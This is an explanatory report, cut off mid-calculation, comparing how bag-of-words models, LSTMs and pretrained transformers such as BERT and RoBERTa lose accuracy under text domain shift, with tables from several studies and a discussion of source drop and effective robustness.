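# Pretrained transformers, LSTMs and bag-of-words models under text domain shift

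## The models, the domain shifts and how degradation is measured

Domain shift is a change in the source, topic or style of text between training and testing while the task stays the same. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews might be tested on restaurant reviews. Classifiers usually become less accurate under domain shift, by an amount that depends on the model. Between 2019 and 2021, several research groups measured this drop for two generations of models. The older models count words or pass them through fairly small neural networks. The newer ones are pretrained transformers, which are large networks trained on unlabelled text before any labelled examples. The transformers usually lost less accuracy, but the reason is hard to establish because the two generations differ in several ways.

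Test text is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the labelled training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen models on both, covering most of the model types a reader needs to know.

### How each model represents a review

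The film reviews "Not good, just loud" and "Good, not just loud" use the same four words in a different order, but only the second is favourable. Every model has to turn a review into numbers before classifying it, and the result depends heavily on how that step handles word order.

A bag-of-words model counts how often each word in its vocabulary occurs in a text and ignores word order. Training gives each word a weight, and a simple classifier adds up the weights of the words present. The reviews "not good, just loud" and "good, not just loud" have the same counts, so they get the same prediction. A word that never occurred in the labelled data has no useful weight, which becomes a problem when the domain changes. Hendrycks and colleagues used this model only for sentiment and sentence similarity because it did too badly on their other tasks.

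Word vectors reduce the vocabulary problem. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe use unlabelled text to learn a fixed list of numbers for each word, and words with similar uses end up with similar lists. If the labelled reviews contain "loud" but never "deafening", some of what the classifier learned about "loud" can carry over to "deafening". The simplest way to use the vectors is to average the four in each review. This also discards word order, so the two reviews remain indistinguishable.

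An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the word vectors one at a time. At each word it combines the new vector with a memory of the preceding words, and learned gates set how much of the old memory stays. After "not", the memory carries a trace of the negation, so "good" changes it differently than at the start of a review. The classifier receives the final state of the memory. A convolutional network, or ConvNet, slides learned filters over short windows of text and keeps each filter's strongest response. One filter might respond to "not good", which occurs in the hostile review but not in the friendly one. In both networks the word vectors come from unlabelled text, but the layers above them start from random values and learn only from the labelled examples.

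Each layer of a transformer uses self-attention to recompute every word's vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the words in the text, with weights computed from the words themselves. The model has no fixed reading direction and is not limited to a window of nearby words. Because the input also encodes each word's position, "good" gets a different vector after "not" than at the start of the sentence.

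For sentence similarity and inference, which involve pairs of sentences, Hendrycks and colleagues had the word-vector models encode each sentence separately and then compared the results by cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two vectors. A BERT-type transformer receives both sentences as one sequence, so words in one can affect the representation of words in the other at every layer. Some of the difference between LSTM and BERT results on these tasks may therefore come from whether the model encodes the sentences separately or together.

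### BERT and its relatives

BERT (Devlin et al., 2018) is a transformer from Google that trains in two stages. The pretraining procedure picks 15% of the word pieces in a passage at random, replaces 80% of these with a placeholder and 10% with a random piece, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The network then predicts the original pieces from the context on both sides. Given "Not ___, just loud", it should favour words like "good" or "clever" over "Tuesday". In a second pretraining task, the network predicts whether one passage followed another in the source document. The pretraining text needs no human labels and comes from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words).

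In the second stage, fine-tuning, the user adds one output layer and continues training all the weights on labelled examples of a single task. This takes less compute than pretraining. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their results from the pretrained model in at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors. BERT Base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and BERT Large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

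RoBERTa keeps BERT's transformer design but changes the training. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded that BERT's training had stopped far too early. They trained longer, in larger batches, and on over 160GB of text compared with BERT's 16GB, adding news, web pages and stories to the books and Wikipedia. They also dropped the next-passage task, chose new masks each time a passage was used, and enlarged the vocabulary of word pieces. Because so much else changed, comparing BERT Large with RoBERTa is only a rough test of more varied pretraining data, although people often use it as one.

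ALBERT and DistilBERT are attempts to make BERT smaller. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it stores far fewer parameters, but it still has to compute every layer. DistilBERT is trained by distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one. It has 6 layers and 66 million parameters, roughly 60% as many parameters as BERT Base.

### What counts as a domain shift

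In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) define a domain as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels. A shift occurs whenever the training data (the source domain) and the test data (the target domain) have different distributions. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed meaning for "domain". Their definition is exact but so wide that examples give a better idea of what researchers tested.

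For sentiment, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on SST-2, a set of short remarks by professional film critics, and tested them on IMDb, which contains full-length reviews by amateurs. They then did the reverse. In natural language inference, a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. It can be trained on transcribed telephone conversations and tested on sentences from letters. In reading comprehension, the model must find the answer to a question in a passage. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of training on Wikipedia passages and testing on Amazon product reviews.

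In such cases, the change is mostly in the part of the text that has little to do with the label. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) calls this background shift. Between film and book reviews, for example, "movie" gives way to "book" while "best" still signals approval. The background is never quite separate from the words that signal the label. Researchers can build a shift by splitting one dataset by its metadata, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with restaurant reviews by cuisine, which keeps the labelling procedure constant. They can also pair two datasets from different makers, but then the annotators and their instructions may change along with the prose. Some inference datasets, for instance, have two labels where others have three. A loss of accuracy across such a pair is due partly to the change in text and partly to differences in how the task is defined.

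Another line of work uses challenge sets, which contain examples written to make a shortcut fail. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being a reason for it. In natural language inference data, for example, a second sentence that repeats the words of the first often follows from it. HANS, a challenge set built from templates, contains many pairs where the words overlap but the second sentence does not follow from the first, like "The doctor advised the lawyer" and "The lawyer advised the doctor". Other challenge sets add a tautology such as "and true is true" to every example, or contain film reviews that people edited just enough to reverse the verdict.

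In an adversarial edit, an attacker inserts phrases into a test example or rewords it to make a model fail. Hendrycks and colleagues left these edits out, arguing that they often have little to do with performance in real use. Ordinary text from a new source can also make a shortcut fail, but only by accident and to an unknown degree, so a good score under domain shift does not prove that a model uses no shortcuts.

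### Source drop

The usual measure of degradation is the source drop, also called the ID/OOD gap:

source drop = ID score − OOD score

The in-domain (ID) score and the score on the new domain both come from the same trained model. Calderon and colleagues also report the target drop, which replaces the ID score with the score the model would have reached had it trained on the new domain. Scores are measured as accuracy for sentiment and inference, the share of exactly matching answers for some reading tests, and a correlation coefficient for sentence similarity. A ten-point drop on one of these measures is therefore not equivalent to a ten-point drop on another.

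Source drop and OOD accuracy can rank two models differently when their ID scores differ. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which model A falls from 80% to 75% and model B from 90% to 76%. Model A has a much smaller source drop, 5 points against 14, but model B has slightly higher OOD accuracy. Neither ranking settles which model copes better with the shift, because that depends on what a model with 90% ID accuracy should be expected to score on the new data. Source drop is also misleading for very weak models, since a classifier that guesses at random between two equally common labels has a source drop of about zero.

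### The probit scale and effective robustness

Comparing many models can show what OOD accuracy to expect from a given ID accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image classifiers of widely different types and plotted the OOD accuracy of each against its ID accuracy. On many shifts the points lay almost exactly on a line. The line became straighter when they put both axes on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The step from 98% to 99% becomes about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%, which fits the intuition that the last errors are the hardest to remove.

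Taori and colleagues turn the trend into a yardstick. They fit a function b to a set of baseline models, so that b(x) is the OOD score to expect from a model with ID score x, and define:

effective robustness = OOD score − b(ID score)

On a probit scale, the baseline for a model with ID accuracy x is b(x) = Φ(s·Φ⁻¹(x) + c), where s is the slope and c is the intercept. For example, if s = 1 and c = −0.3, the baseline predicts 70.6% OOD accuracy for model A, which has 80% ID accuracy, and 83.7% for model B, which has 90%. If model A's actual OOD accuracy is 75% and model B's is 76%, their effective robustness is +4.4 and −7.7 points, respectively.

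Two models on the same line, with source accuracies of 80% and 90%, have source drops of 9.4 and 6.3 points. The more accurate model loses less, but both have an effective robustness of zero. With a flatter line (s = 0.5, c = 0.2), the drops become 6.7 and 10.0 points, and the more accurate model loses more. A smaller source drop in a more accurate model such as BERT is therefore little evidence of robustness until someone has fitted the trend for that particular shift.

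The exact choice of scale has little effect on the fit. Taori and colleagues fitted their baseline on the logit scale, log(p/(1−p)), which has a similar shape to the probit. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that a straight line explains 98.1% of the variance in raw accuracies, 99.6% after the probit and 99.8% after the logit. A good fit is also weaker evidence of a law than it looks, because *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) derives conditions under which trends appear straight on probit axes for quite general reasons.

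A linear baseline does not work for every shift. Miller and colleagues found that tissue-slide classifiers with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital, which leaves no trend to measure against. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that the relation remains curved even on probit axes when the training data contain spurious correlations, in which case a linear baseline would overstate some models' robustness. Shortcuts in natural language inference data are spurious correlations of this kind.

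The result also depends on which models are used to fit the baseline. Taori and colleagues used models trained only on the standard image set. Awadalla and colleagues, who brought the method to question answering, used fully fine-tuned transformers, so the effective robustness of such transformers averages about zero by construction. Their scale can compare ways of adapting a transformer, but it cannot show an advantage of BERT over an LSTM because the baseline includes no LSTMs. A change to a model can also raise its effective robustness while lowering both in-distribution and OOD accuracy, which is why Taori and colleagues also check whether OOD accuracy increased.

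### Four differences at once

When BERT's score drops less than an LSTM's on a new domain, at least four differences could be responsible. BERT's whole network is pretrained, while only the LSTM's word vectors are. BERT also uses self-attention instead of recurrence, is usually much larger, and usually starts from a higher in-distribution score. The thirteen models tested by Hendrycks and colleagues do not separate the effects of these differences, because they include no transformer without pretraining and no LSTM pretrained the way BERT was.

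Effective robustness adjusts for ID accuracy but does not separate the effects of the other three differences, which themselves partly determine ID accuracy. If pretraining raises accuracy on the old domain, and accuracy on the new domain rises along the usual trend, pretraining has helped even though it has added no effective robustness. To separate the three effects, an experimenter has to hold two of the differences fixed and vary the third, for example by training the same transformer with and without pretraining.

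Comparisons within the BERT family only partly separate the effect of the model itself from that of its pretraining text. BERT Base and BERT Large share their pretraining text and differ in size, while BERT Large and RoBERTa are close in size but differ in pretraining text, length of training and the other changes that Liu and colleagues made. Awadalla and colleagues had the same problem with later transformers, because the architectures they compared had not all been pretrained on the same corpus.

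## What the comparisons found on each task

Hendrycks and colleagues compared eight earlier models with five pretrained transformers on four tasks and seven datasets. The earlier models are a bag-of-words classifier, six networks built on word vectors (a word-averaging model, an LSTM and a ConvNet, each with word2vec and with GloVe), and DocQA, a reading-comprehension network that uses GloVe vectors. The transformers are DistilBERT, ALBERT, BERT Base, BERT Large and RoBERTa Large.

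In every comparison, the experimenters train a model on labelled text from one source, choose its settings by its score on held-out text from that source, and test it on another source with no further training. In domain adaptation, a model also learns from text of the new domain before the test. Hendrycks and colleagues left that step out because they wanted to measure robustness to unforeseen shifts. They restricted only the fine-tuning data, so a transformer's pretraining corpus may still contain text much like the new domain.

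One shift pairs two datasets, SST-2 and IMDb. The experimenters created each of the others by dividing a single dataset: Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine, Amazon reviews by product category, the similarity dataset STS-B by where its sentences came from, the reading dataset ReCoRD by news outlet, and the inference dataset MultiNLI by genre.

The scores below come from the appendix to Hendrycks and colleagues' paper. The training source is before the arrow and the new source is after it. Similarity scores are correlations multiplied by 100, reading scores are percentages of exact matches, and the rest are accuracies in per cent. A dash means the paper reports no score for that model on that shift.

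| Shift | Bag of words | LSTM (word2vec) | ConvNet (GloVe) | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: SST-2 to IMDb | 80.6 → 73.9 | 87.5 → 78.0 | 84.8 → 81.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| Sentiment: IMDb to SST-2 | 85.9 → 78.3 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.0 → 80.0 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Sentiment: American to Chinese food | 87.2 → 82.4 | 88.0 → 87.2 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 93.0 → 90.8 |
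| Sentiment: Italian to Chinese food | 87.2 → 79.6 | 89.6 → 83.8 | 90.8 → 85.8 | 91.6 → 89.6 | 94.2 → 92.4 |
| Similarity: image to video captions | 39.7 → 4.4 | 75.7 → 38.3 | 81.8 → 57.8 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Similarity: video to image captions | 60.7 → 19.3 | 85.9 → 45.6 | 87.4 → 51.9 | 92.4 → 85.8 | 94.9 → 90.4 |
| Similarity: headlines to MSRpar news | 26.8 → 10.1 | 66.2 → −1.9 | 69.6 → 10.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
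| Similarity: MSRpar news to headlines | 47.0 → −9.7 | 46.7 → 10.3 | 46.2 → 30.6 | 78.8 → 73.0 | 86.8 → 83.9 |
| Reading: CNN to Daily Mail | – | – | – | 53.2 → 46.7 | 71.5 → 72.2 |
| Reading: Daily Mail to CNN | – | – | – | 48.2 → 51.8 | 73.0 → 73.0 |
| Inference: telephone to letters | – | – | – | 81.4 → 82.3 | 89.6 → 90.0 |
| Inference: telephone to face-to-face | – | – | – | 81.4 → 80.8 | 89.6 → 89.4 |

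### Sentiment

Every model's accuracy falls by a few points from the short remarks in SST-2 to the full-length reviews in IMDb, and most of the transformers have no clear advantage in this source drop. BERT Base loses 4.4 points and BERT Large loses 5.3, while the ConvNet with GloVe vectors loses 3.8 and the LSTM with GloVe vectors loses 5.3. RoBERTa loses 2.8 points and is the only transformer in this table that loses less than all the older models. The transformers are still much more accurate on IMDb, at 87.5% to 92.8% compared with 82.1% for the best older model.

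In the opposite direction, with training on IMDb and testing on SST-2, BERT Base loses much less accuracy than the older models. On IMDb, the LSTM with GloVe vectors scores 91.3%, both ConvNets 91.0% and BERT Base 91.8%. On SST-2, BERT Base still scores 87.6%, while the ConvNets fall to 83.0% and 80.0% and the LSTM to 79.9%. The in-distribution scores, all within one point of each other, give almost no indication of this gap. A plausible reason for the asymmetry between the two directions is that a long review usually contains several signals of the writer's verdict, so a classifier can miss some and still get the label right, while a one-line remark contains only one or two.

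The LSTM with word2vec vectors has the largest loss in either direction, falling from 89.9% to 63.7%. The same network with GloVe vectors keeps 16 points more, so an LSTM's measured loss on this shift depends heavily on which version is tested. GloVe is not better for every model, since the ConvNet does better on SST-2 with word2vec. The bag-of-words classifier loses only 7.6 points. The tables give one score for each combination and no spread over repeated training runs, so an unlucky run could account for part of the word2vec LSTM's drop.

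For restaurant reviews, a change of cuisine has little effect on any model that takes word order into account. From American to Chinese restaurants, the LSTM with word2vec vectors loses 0.8 points and RoBERTa loses 2.2. Across all twelve transfers between the four cuisines (American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese), the mean source drop is 0.8 points for that LSTM, 0.7 for the ConvNet with GloVe vectors, 0.8 for BERT Base and 0.9 for RoBERTa. DistilBERT scores about half a point higher on the new cuisines than on the old. The models that ignore word order lose more, with mean drops of 2.5 points for the bag of words and 2.4 and 3.9 for the two averages of word vectors.

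Hendrycks and colleagues call the pretrained transformers "typically the most robust" on the Yelp data. They are the most accurate on the new cuisine, where RoBERTa averages about 92% and the word2vec LSTM about 88%, but RoBERTa's lead was just as large on the cuisine both had trained on. The individual drops in accuracy between cuisines are also too small to rank the models by. Nearly every score in the Yelp table is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests test sets of 500 reviews. At that size, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

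Changes in Yelp reviews over time also have little effect on classifiers. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, trained a model to predict star ratings on a million Yelp reviews from 2006 to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2019. Its largest shortfall against a model trained on the later years was 3.1%, on reviews from 2018.

The Amazon results are less useful for comparing models because Hendrycks and colleagues report only BERT Base on this dataset. They took 50,000 reviews from each of seven categories (five kinds of clothing and shoes, plus music and films) and had the model predict a rating from one to five stars. BERT Base transfers well between men's, women's and baby clothing but does badly when trained on baby clothing and tested on music, a shift they consider closer to a domain adaptation problem. The scores show that a pretrained transformer can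 fail when the product changes enough, but not whether an LSTM would have done even worse.

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) does include older models in its comparison on Amazon text. It trains several classifiers on 3,400 IMDb reviews and tests them on Yelp reviews, Amazon reviews from six categories (such as appliances and magazines) and Twitter posts. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier over bag-of-words features. The BiLSTM reads the text in both directions and starts from random word vectors. ELMo is an LSTM pretrained on unlabelled text, and its output is the input to a second LSTM. Accuracies are in per cent.

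| Test text | SVM | BiLSTM | LSTM with ELMo | BERT Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (training source) | 85.1 | 80.4 | 82.4 | 90.2 |
| Yelp | 81.8 | 78.0 | 82.0 | 85.3 |
| Amazon | 74.7 | 65.9 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| Twitter | 61.2 | 55.3 | 69.5 | 79.3 |

BERT has the highest accuracy in every row, but its source drop is the smallest only on Twitter, where it loses 10.9 points and the BiLSTM loses 25.1. On Amazon reviews, BERT loses 10.2 points, about the same as the SVM's 10.4, while the LSTM with ELMo loses 3.3. On Yelp reviews, BERT loses 4.9 points, twice as much as the BiLSTM. BERT's advantage in source drop thus appears when the text changes from reviews to tweets and is weak or absent when one kind of review replaces another. The BiLSTM had a small training set of 3,400 reviews and no pretrained word vectors, so its scores are not a fair estimate of what LSTMs could do.

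### Sentence similarity

The older models lose far more on sentence similarity than on sentiment. In STS-B, people rated how close two sentences are in meaning, and a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and theirs, with zero meaning no linear relation. The sentences come from image captions, video captions (MSRvid), news headlines, and longer news sentences (MSRpar). The losses occur even though the shifts seem mild, since each one that Hendrycks and colleagues tested stays within captions or within news.

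When the text shifts from image captions to video captions, the LSTM with word2vec vectors falls from 75.7 to 38.3, and an average of GloVe vectors falls from 61.2 to 6.1. BERT Base loses 2.3 points, and RoBERTa stays level (94.2 and 94.3). The mean drop over the four shifts is about 46 points for the word2vec LSTM, 33 for the GloVe ConvNet, 8 for BERT Base and 6 for RoBERTa. No other task in the study shows such a clear difference between the pretrained transformers and the older models.

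Transformers' scores can also drop sharply on this task. From headlines to MSRpar, BERT Large falls by 24.7 points and RoBERTa by 15.8. The bag-of-words model falls by 16.7, slightly less than BERT Base's 17.1, but it started at only 26.8 and could not lose much. It scores 10.1 in the new domain, against 69.9 for BERT Base, even though it would count as the more robust of the two by the drop alone.

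The similarity results are weaker evidence about domain shift than their size suggests. The older models had often not learned the task properly even without a shift. When trained and tested on MSRpar, none of them scores above 51, while the transformers score 79 to 87. The older models also encode the two sentences separately, while BERT encodes them together. The experiment includes no older model that encodes them together, so it cannot show how much of the difference is due to joint encoding.

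### Reading comprehension

ReCoRD consists of passages from CNN and Daily Mail articles with automatically generated questions, and a model scores a point only if its answer matches exactly. After training on CNN articles, DocQA, the only older model in this comparison, scores 39.0% on CNN and 29.7% on the Daily Mail, a loss of 9.3 points. DistilBERT loses 10.2 points, BERT Base 6.6 and BERT Large 7.4, and RoBERTa gains 0.7.

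When the models are trained on the Daily Mail and tested on CNN, most of these losses become gains. DocQA improves by 6.2 points, DistilBERT by 7.2, BERT Base by 3.6 and BERT Large by 4.3, while RoBERTa scores 73.0% on both test sets. A change of outlet alone is unlikely to lower scores in one direction and raise them in the other. Hendrycks and colleagues infer that CNN is the easier test set, so the source drop on ReCoRD reflects both the difference in difficulty and the effect of the shift.

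RoBERTa is unusual in that it scores about the same on both halves. Hendrycks and colleagues credit larger models with more pretraining data for closing the gap, but the news in RoBERTa's pretraining text may instead explain its result. The ReCoRD scores are consistent with either explanation. DistilBERT's losses and gains are slightly larger than DocQA's, so pretraining does not guarantee a smaller gap on this dataset.

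### Natural language inference

For inference, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on MultiNLI pairs from telephone conversations and tested them on letters and face-to-face conversations. Scores hardly changed. BERT Large scored 84.0% on telephone conversations, 85.1% on letters and 83.2% on face-to-face conversations, and the largest change for any model was DistilBERT's 1.9-point drop on letters. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a demonstration that pretrained transformers can withstand various kinds of shift. But all four models in their table are pretrained transformers, so it gives no evidence of an advantage over LSTMs, and results from the dataset's creators suggest that any such advantage was small on these genres.

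Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, introduced MultiNLI with 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres, including government documents, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 commission. Only five genres have training data. The "matched" test set covers these five and the "mismatched" test set the other five, so the difference between the two scores is a source drop. The three models that they trained on MultiNLI have almost none:

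- CBOW, which adds up the word vectors of each sentence, scores 64.8% on matched genres and 64.5% on mismatched ones.
- A BiLSTM scores 66.9% on both.
- ESIM, an LSTM network that also uses attention to compare the words of the two sentences, scores 72.3% and 72.1%.

Other teams obtained the same result. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) describes a public competition on MultiNLI in which all the entries used bidirectional LSTMs. None scored more than one point lower on mismatched genres than on matched ones, and several scored slightly higher. The organisers had not expected this and suggested that the systems had learned representations of meaning that were reasonably independent of domain.

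Williams and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that genres differ in difficulty for reasons nobody controlled, which could hide an effect of the mismatch, and they expected the effect to become more visible as models improved. Another experiment in their paper supports this caution. When they trained CBOW on telephone conversations alone, it scored 62.2% on that genre and an average of 5.5 points less on the other nine. Part of the LSTMs' stability across genres may therefore come from training on five genres.

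The telephone-only CBOW model is also the closest thing to an older baseline for the shift in Hendrycks and colleagues' table. It loses 2.9 points on letters and gains 0.8 on face-to-face conversations, while BERT Base gains 0.9 on letters and loses 0.7 on conversations. The two experiments differ in their details, but they do not suggest a large gap between a sum of word vectors and a transformer on these two targets. Both targets are also among the mildest available. The CBOW model loses more on every other genre except fiction, which ties with letters. It loses about nine points on magazine articles and on the 9/11 report, so either would have been a more demanding test for BERT.

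A clear advantage does appear when the whole dataset changes. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2018) tested six models across MultiNLI, SNLI and SICK. SNLI is an older inference dataset in which the first sentence of each pair is an image caption. Its annotators received nearly the same instructions as MultiNLI's, so the labels should mean the same thing in both. SICK also draws on captions, but an automatic procedure built its sentence pairs. The accuracies below are in per cent, with the training dataset before the arrow.

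| Shift | BiLSTM | ESIM | BERT Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI to MultiNLI | 86.1 → 55.7 | 88.0 → 59.2 | 90.4 → 75.5 |
| MultiNLI to SNLI | 73.1 → 63.8 | 76.8 → 66.4 | 84.0 → 80.4 |
| SNLI to SICK | 86.1 → 54.5 | 88.0 → 54.3 | 90.4 → 56.9 |
| MultiNLI to SICK | 73.1 → 54.1 | 76.8 → 47.9 | 84.0 → 55.0 |

When trained on either SNLI or MultiNLI and tested on the other, BERT loses less than half as much performance as the BiLSTM. Like BERT, ESIM lets the words of one sentence interact with those of the other, but its losses are close to the BiLSTM's, so this interaction alone does not explain BERT's advantage on this task.

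On SICK the advantage disappears. BERT is still the most accurate of the three models, but only by a few points, and because it starts higher it loses more than the BiLSTM, 29.0 points against 19.0 after training on MultiNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis argue that SICK uses a narrower, more logical notion of contradiction. In one SICK pair, the first sentence describes a child running over fallen leaves and the second describes a child lying on a leaf-covered gravel road. The pair is labeled neutral, presumably because there could be two children. After training on SNLI, BERT predicts a contradiction, which fits the SNLI convention of treating two different scenes as contradictory. This kind of error comes from a change in what the labels mean, so understanding the new text better would not prevent it.

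Figures for such transfers also depend on the implementation. The BiLSTM that Williams and colleagues trained on MultiNLI scored 50.8% on SNLI, while Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's version scored 63.8%. The gap is larger for ESIM trained on MultiNLI, which scores 25.1% on SICK in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020), about half of what Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found. In the same study, it scores 27.5% on SciTail, a science dataset with two labels. Both scores are far below chance, which suggests that the labels were mismatched, so BERT Base's apparent 39-point lead on SciTail is poor evidence of robustness. On RTE, a collection of older inference problems, the study found that BERT Base loses 8.1 points, ESIM 11.1, and InferSent, a BiLSTM-based model, 8.7.

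### Detecting text from another source

Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models trained on SST-2 could detect text from other sources, which would let a system abstain or pass the case on. For an input x, the anomaly score is −max p(y|x), the negative of the probability that the model assigns to its most likely label, so less confident predictions get higher scores. They mixed SST-2 test reviews with text from five other sources, such as newsgroup posts and image captions, and set the threshold to catch 95% of the outside texts. The false alarm rate is the share of SST-2 reviews flagged at that threshold, and random flagging would give 95%. The mean rate was 92.2% for the LSTM with word2vec vectors, 88.4% for the bag of words and 63.1% for the GloVe ConvNet. Even BERT Large, the best detector, wrongly flagged 30.5% of the reviews on average. On newsgroup posts the bag-of-words model's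 rate reached 100%, which is worse than chance, because such models are often more confident about outside text than about film reviews. RoBERTa had the smallest losses on the film reviews, but its mean false alarm rate was 43.0%, compared with 33.0% for BERT Base. Staying accurate on new text and recognising that it is new are evidently separate abilities.

### Where the advantage appears

Noisy data can reverse the ranking of pretrained transformers and traditional models. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models on partly noisy datasets and found that the transformers gave less robust representations. This finding is about data quality, which can vary within a single domain, so it does not contradict the results for clean text from a new source.

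On clean text, the best pretrained transformer in each study had the highest accuracy or correlation on every new source where older models were also scored. Transformers' advantage in source drop was much less consistent. They lost far less than older models when moving from one kind of caption to another, from long film reviews to short ones, from reviews to tweets, and between SNLI and MultiNLI. They had little or no advantage across cuisines or from film reviews to restaurant reviews, and the older models were already stable across the genres of MultiNLI. In most of these cases the older models lost only a few points, so pretraining or a better architecture could not reduce the drop by much. On SICK, however, every model lost heavily, and BERT lost at least as much as the others. An explanation of the smaller drops therefore has to account for both the shift from IMDb to SST-2, where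 models with nearly equal in-distribution scores had very different scores on the new source, and the shifts where a transformer was much more accurate but its drop was no smaller.

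## The view that higher in-distribution accuracy explains the smaller drops

The simplest explanation for the transformers' smaller drops is that they were more accurate to begin with. On this view, a model's OOD score depends only on its ID score, and the relationship is the same for all models trained on the same data. Pretraining and self-attention would then help on new text only by raising the ID score, and an LSTM that matched BERT on the old domain would also match it on the new one. Testing this requires many models with a wide range of scores, and old and new test sets that differ in little besides the source of the text. The comparisons of a dozen models in the previous section meet neither condition, but a large study of reading comprehension comes close.

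### New test sets for SQuAD

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) uses SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build SQuAD, paid crowdworkers read paragraphs from Wikipedia, wrote questions about them and marked the words in the paragraph that answer each question. A model receives the paragraph and the question and must pick out the answer, a task called extractive question answering. The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "Michael Jackson" and the model returns "singer Michael Jackson", two of its three words are right (precision 2/3) and it has found both words of the answer (recall 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 80% in this example, while the exact-match score is zero.

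The researchers built four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each, from Wikipedia, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They reused the original interface, instructions and time limits, adjusted the original pay for inflation, and sampled passages to match the original lengths. A drop on the Amazon set should therefore reflect the text and the questions it prompts rather than a change in data collection. The new Wikipedia set is the control. If years of competition had tuned models to the old test questions, or if the copied procedure differed in an important way, scores would fall there too, but they fell by only 1.5 F1 points on average.

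SQuAD's public leaderboard required teams to upload working systems, so Miller and colleagues could run more than 100 of its models exactly as submitted. The oldest well-known entry is BiDAF (2016), which encodes the passage and question with LSTMs and uses attention to relate the two. The most recent include the large pretrained transformers BERT and XLNet. The models' F1 scores on the original test set range from 54.7 to 95.1.

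The graduate students and postdocs on the research team also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 training examples with feedback. They averaged 95.1 on SQuAD, the same as the best model.

### One trend across two generations

On each new test set, the models' scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against their SQuAD scores. The table gives the average drops and the fitted lines. R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for.

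| New test set | Models' average drop (F1) | Humans' average drop (F1) | Slope, raw scores | R², raw scores | Slope, probit scale | R², probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

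The slope for Amazon reviews is 1.36, so each additional point on SQuAD goes with 1.36 points on Amazon, and more accurate models have smaller drops. On the *New York Times* set the slope is almost exactly 1, and accuracy makes little difference to the drop. BiDAF loses 3.3 points there and BERT Large 2.1, compared with 21.0 and 11.9 on Amazon. The view can therefore explain why the transformers' advantage in source drop was so uneven across tasks, without assuming that transformers are especially robust. Every model loses little when the line is close to the diagonal, so BERT has little to gain. If the slope is below 1, the better model loses more.

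The leaderboard also contains some direct comparisons between an LSTM system and a BERT system of about the same accuracy. An ensemble (several trained copies that vote) of BiDAF networks with ELMo features scores 87.4 on SQuAD, and an unusually weak BERT entry called BERT-COMPOUND scores 87.8. The ensemble loses 12.9 points on Reddit and 3.4 on the *New York Times*, while BERT-COMPOUND loses 13.0 and 3.5. BERT has no advantage when the SQuAD scores are nearly equal, as the view predicts. However, ELMo is also pretrained, so this pair is evidence against an advantage specific to transformers but doesn't show whether pretraining has an effect of its own.

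### The Amazon drops on a probit scale

The slopes in the table differ a good deal between the raw and probit scales. On Amazon, the slope is 1.36 on the raw scale and 0.95, close to 1, on the probit scale. A slope of 1 would mean that the change of text lowers every model's score by the same distance on the probit scale. Four models from the Amazon results show how the same probit distance can produce very different raw drops. The F1 scores below come from Miller and colleagues, and the probit values were calculated for this report.

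For BiDAF, the calculation has three steps:

1. Convert the SQuAD score: Φ⁻¹(0.772) = 0.745.
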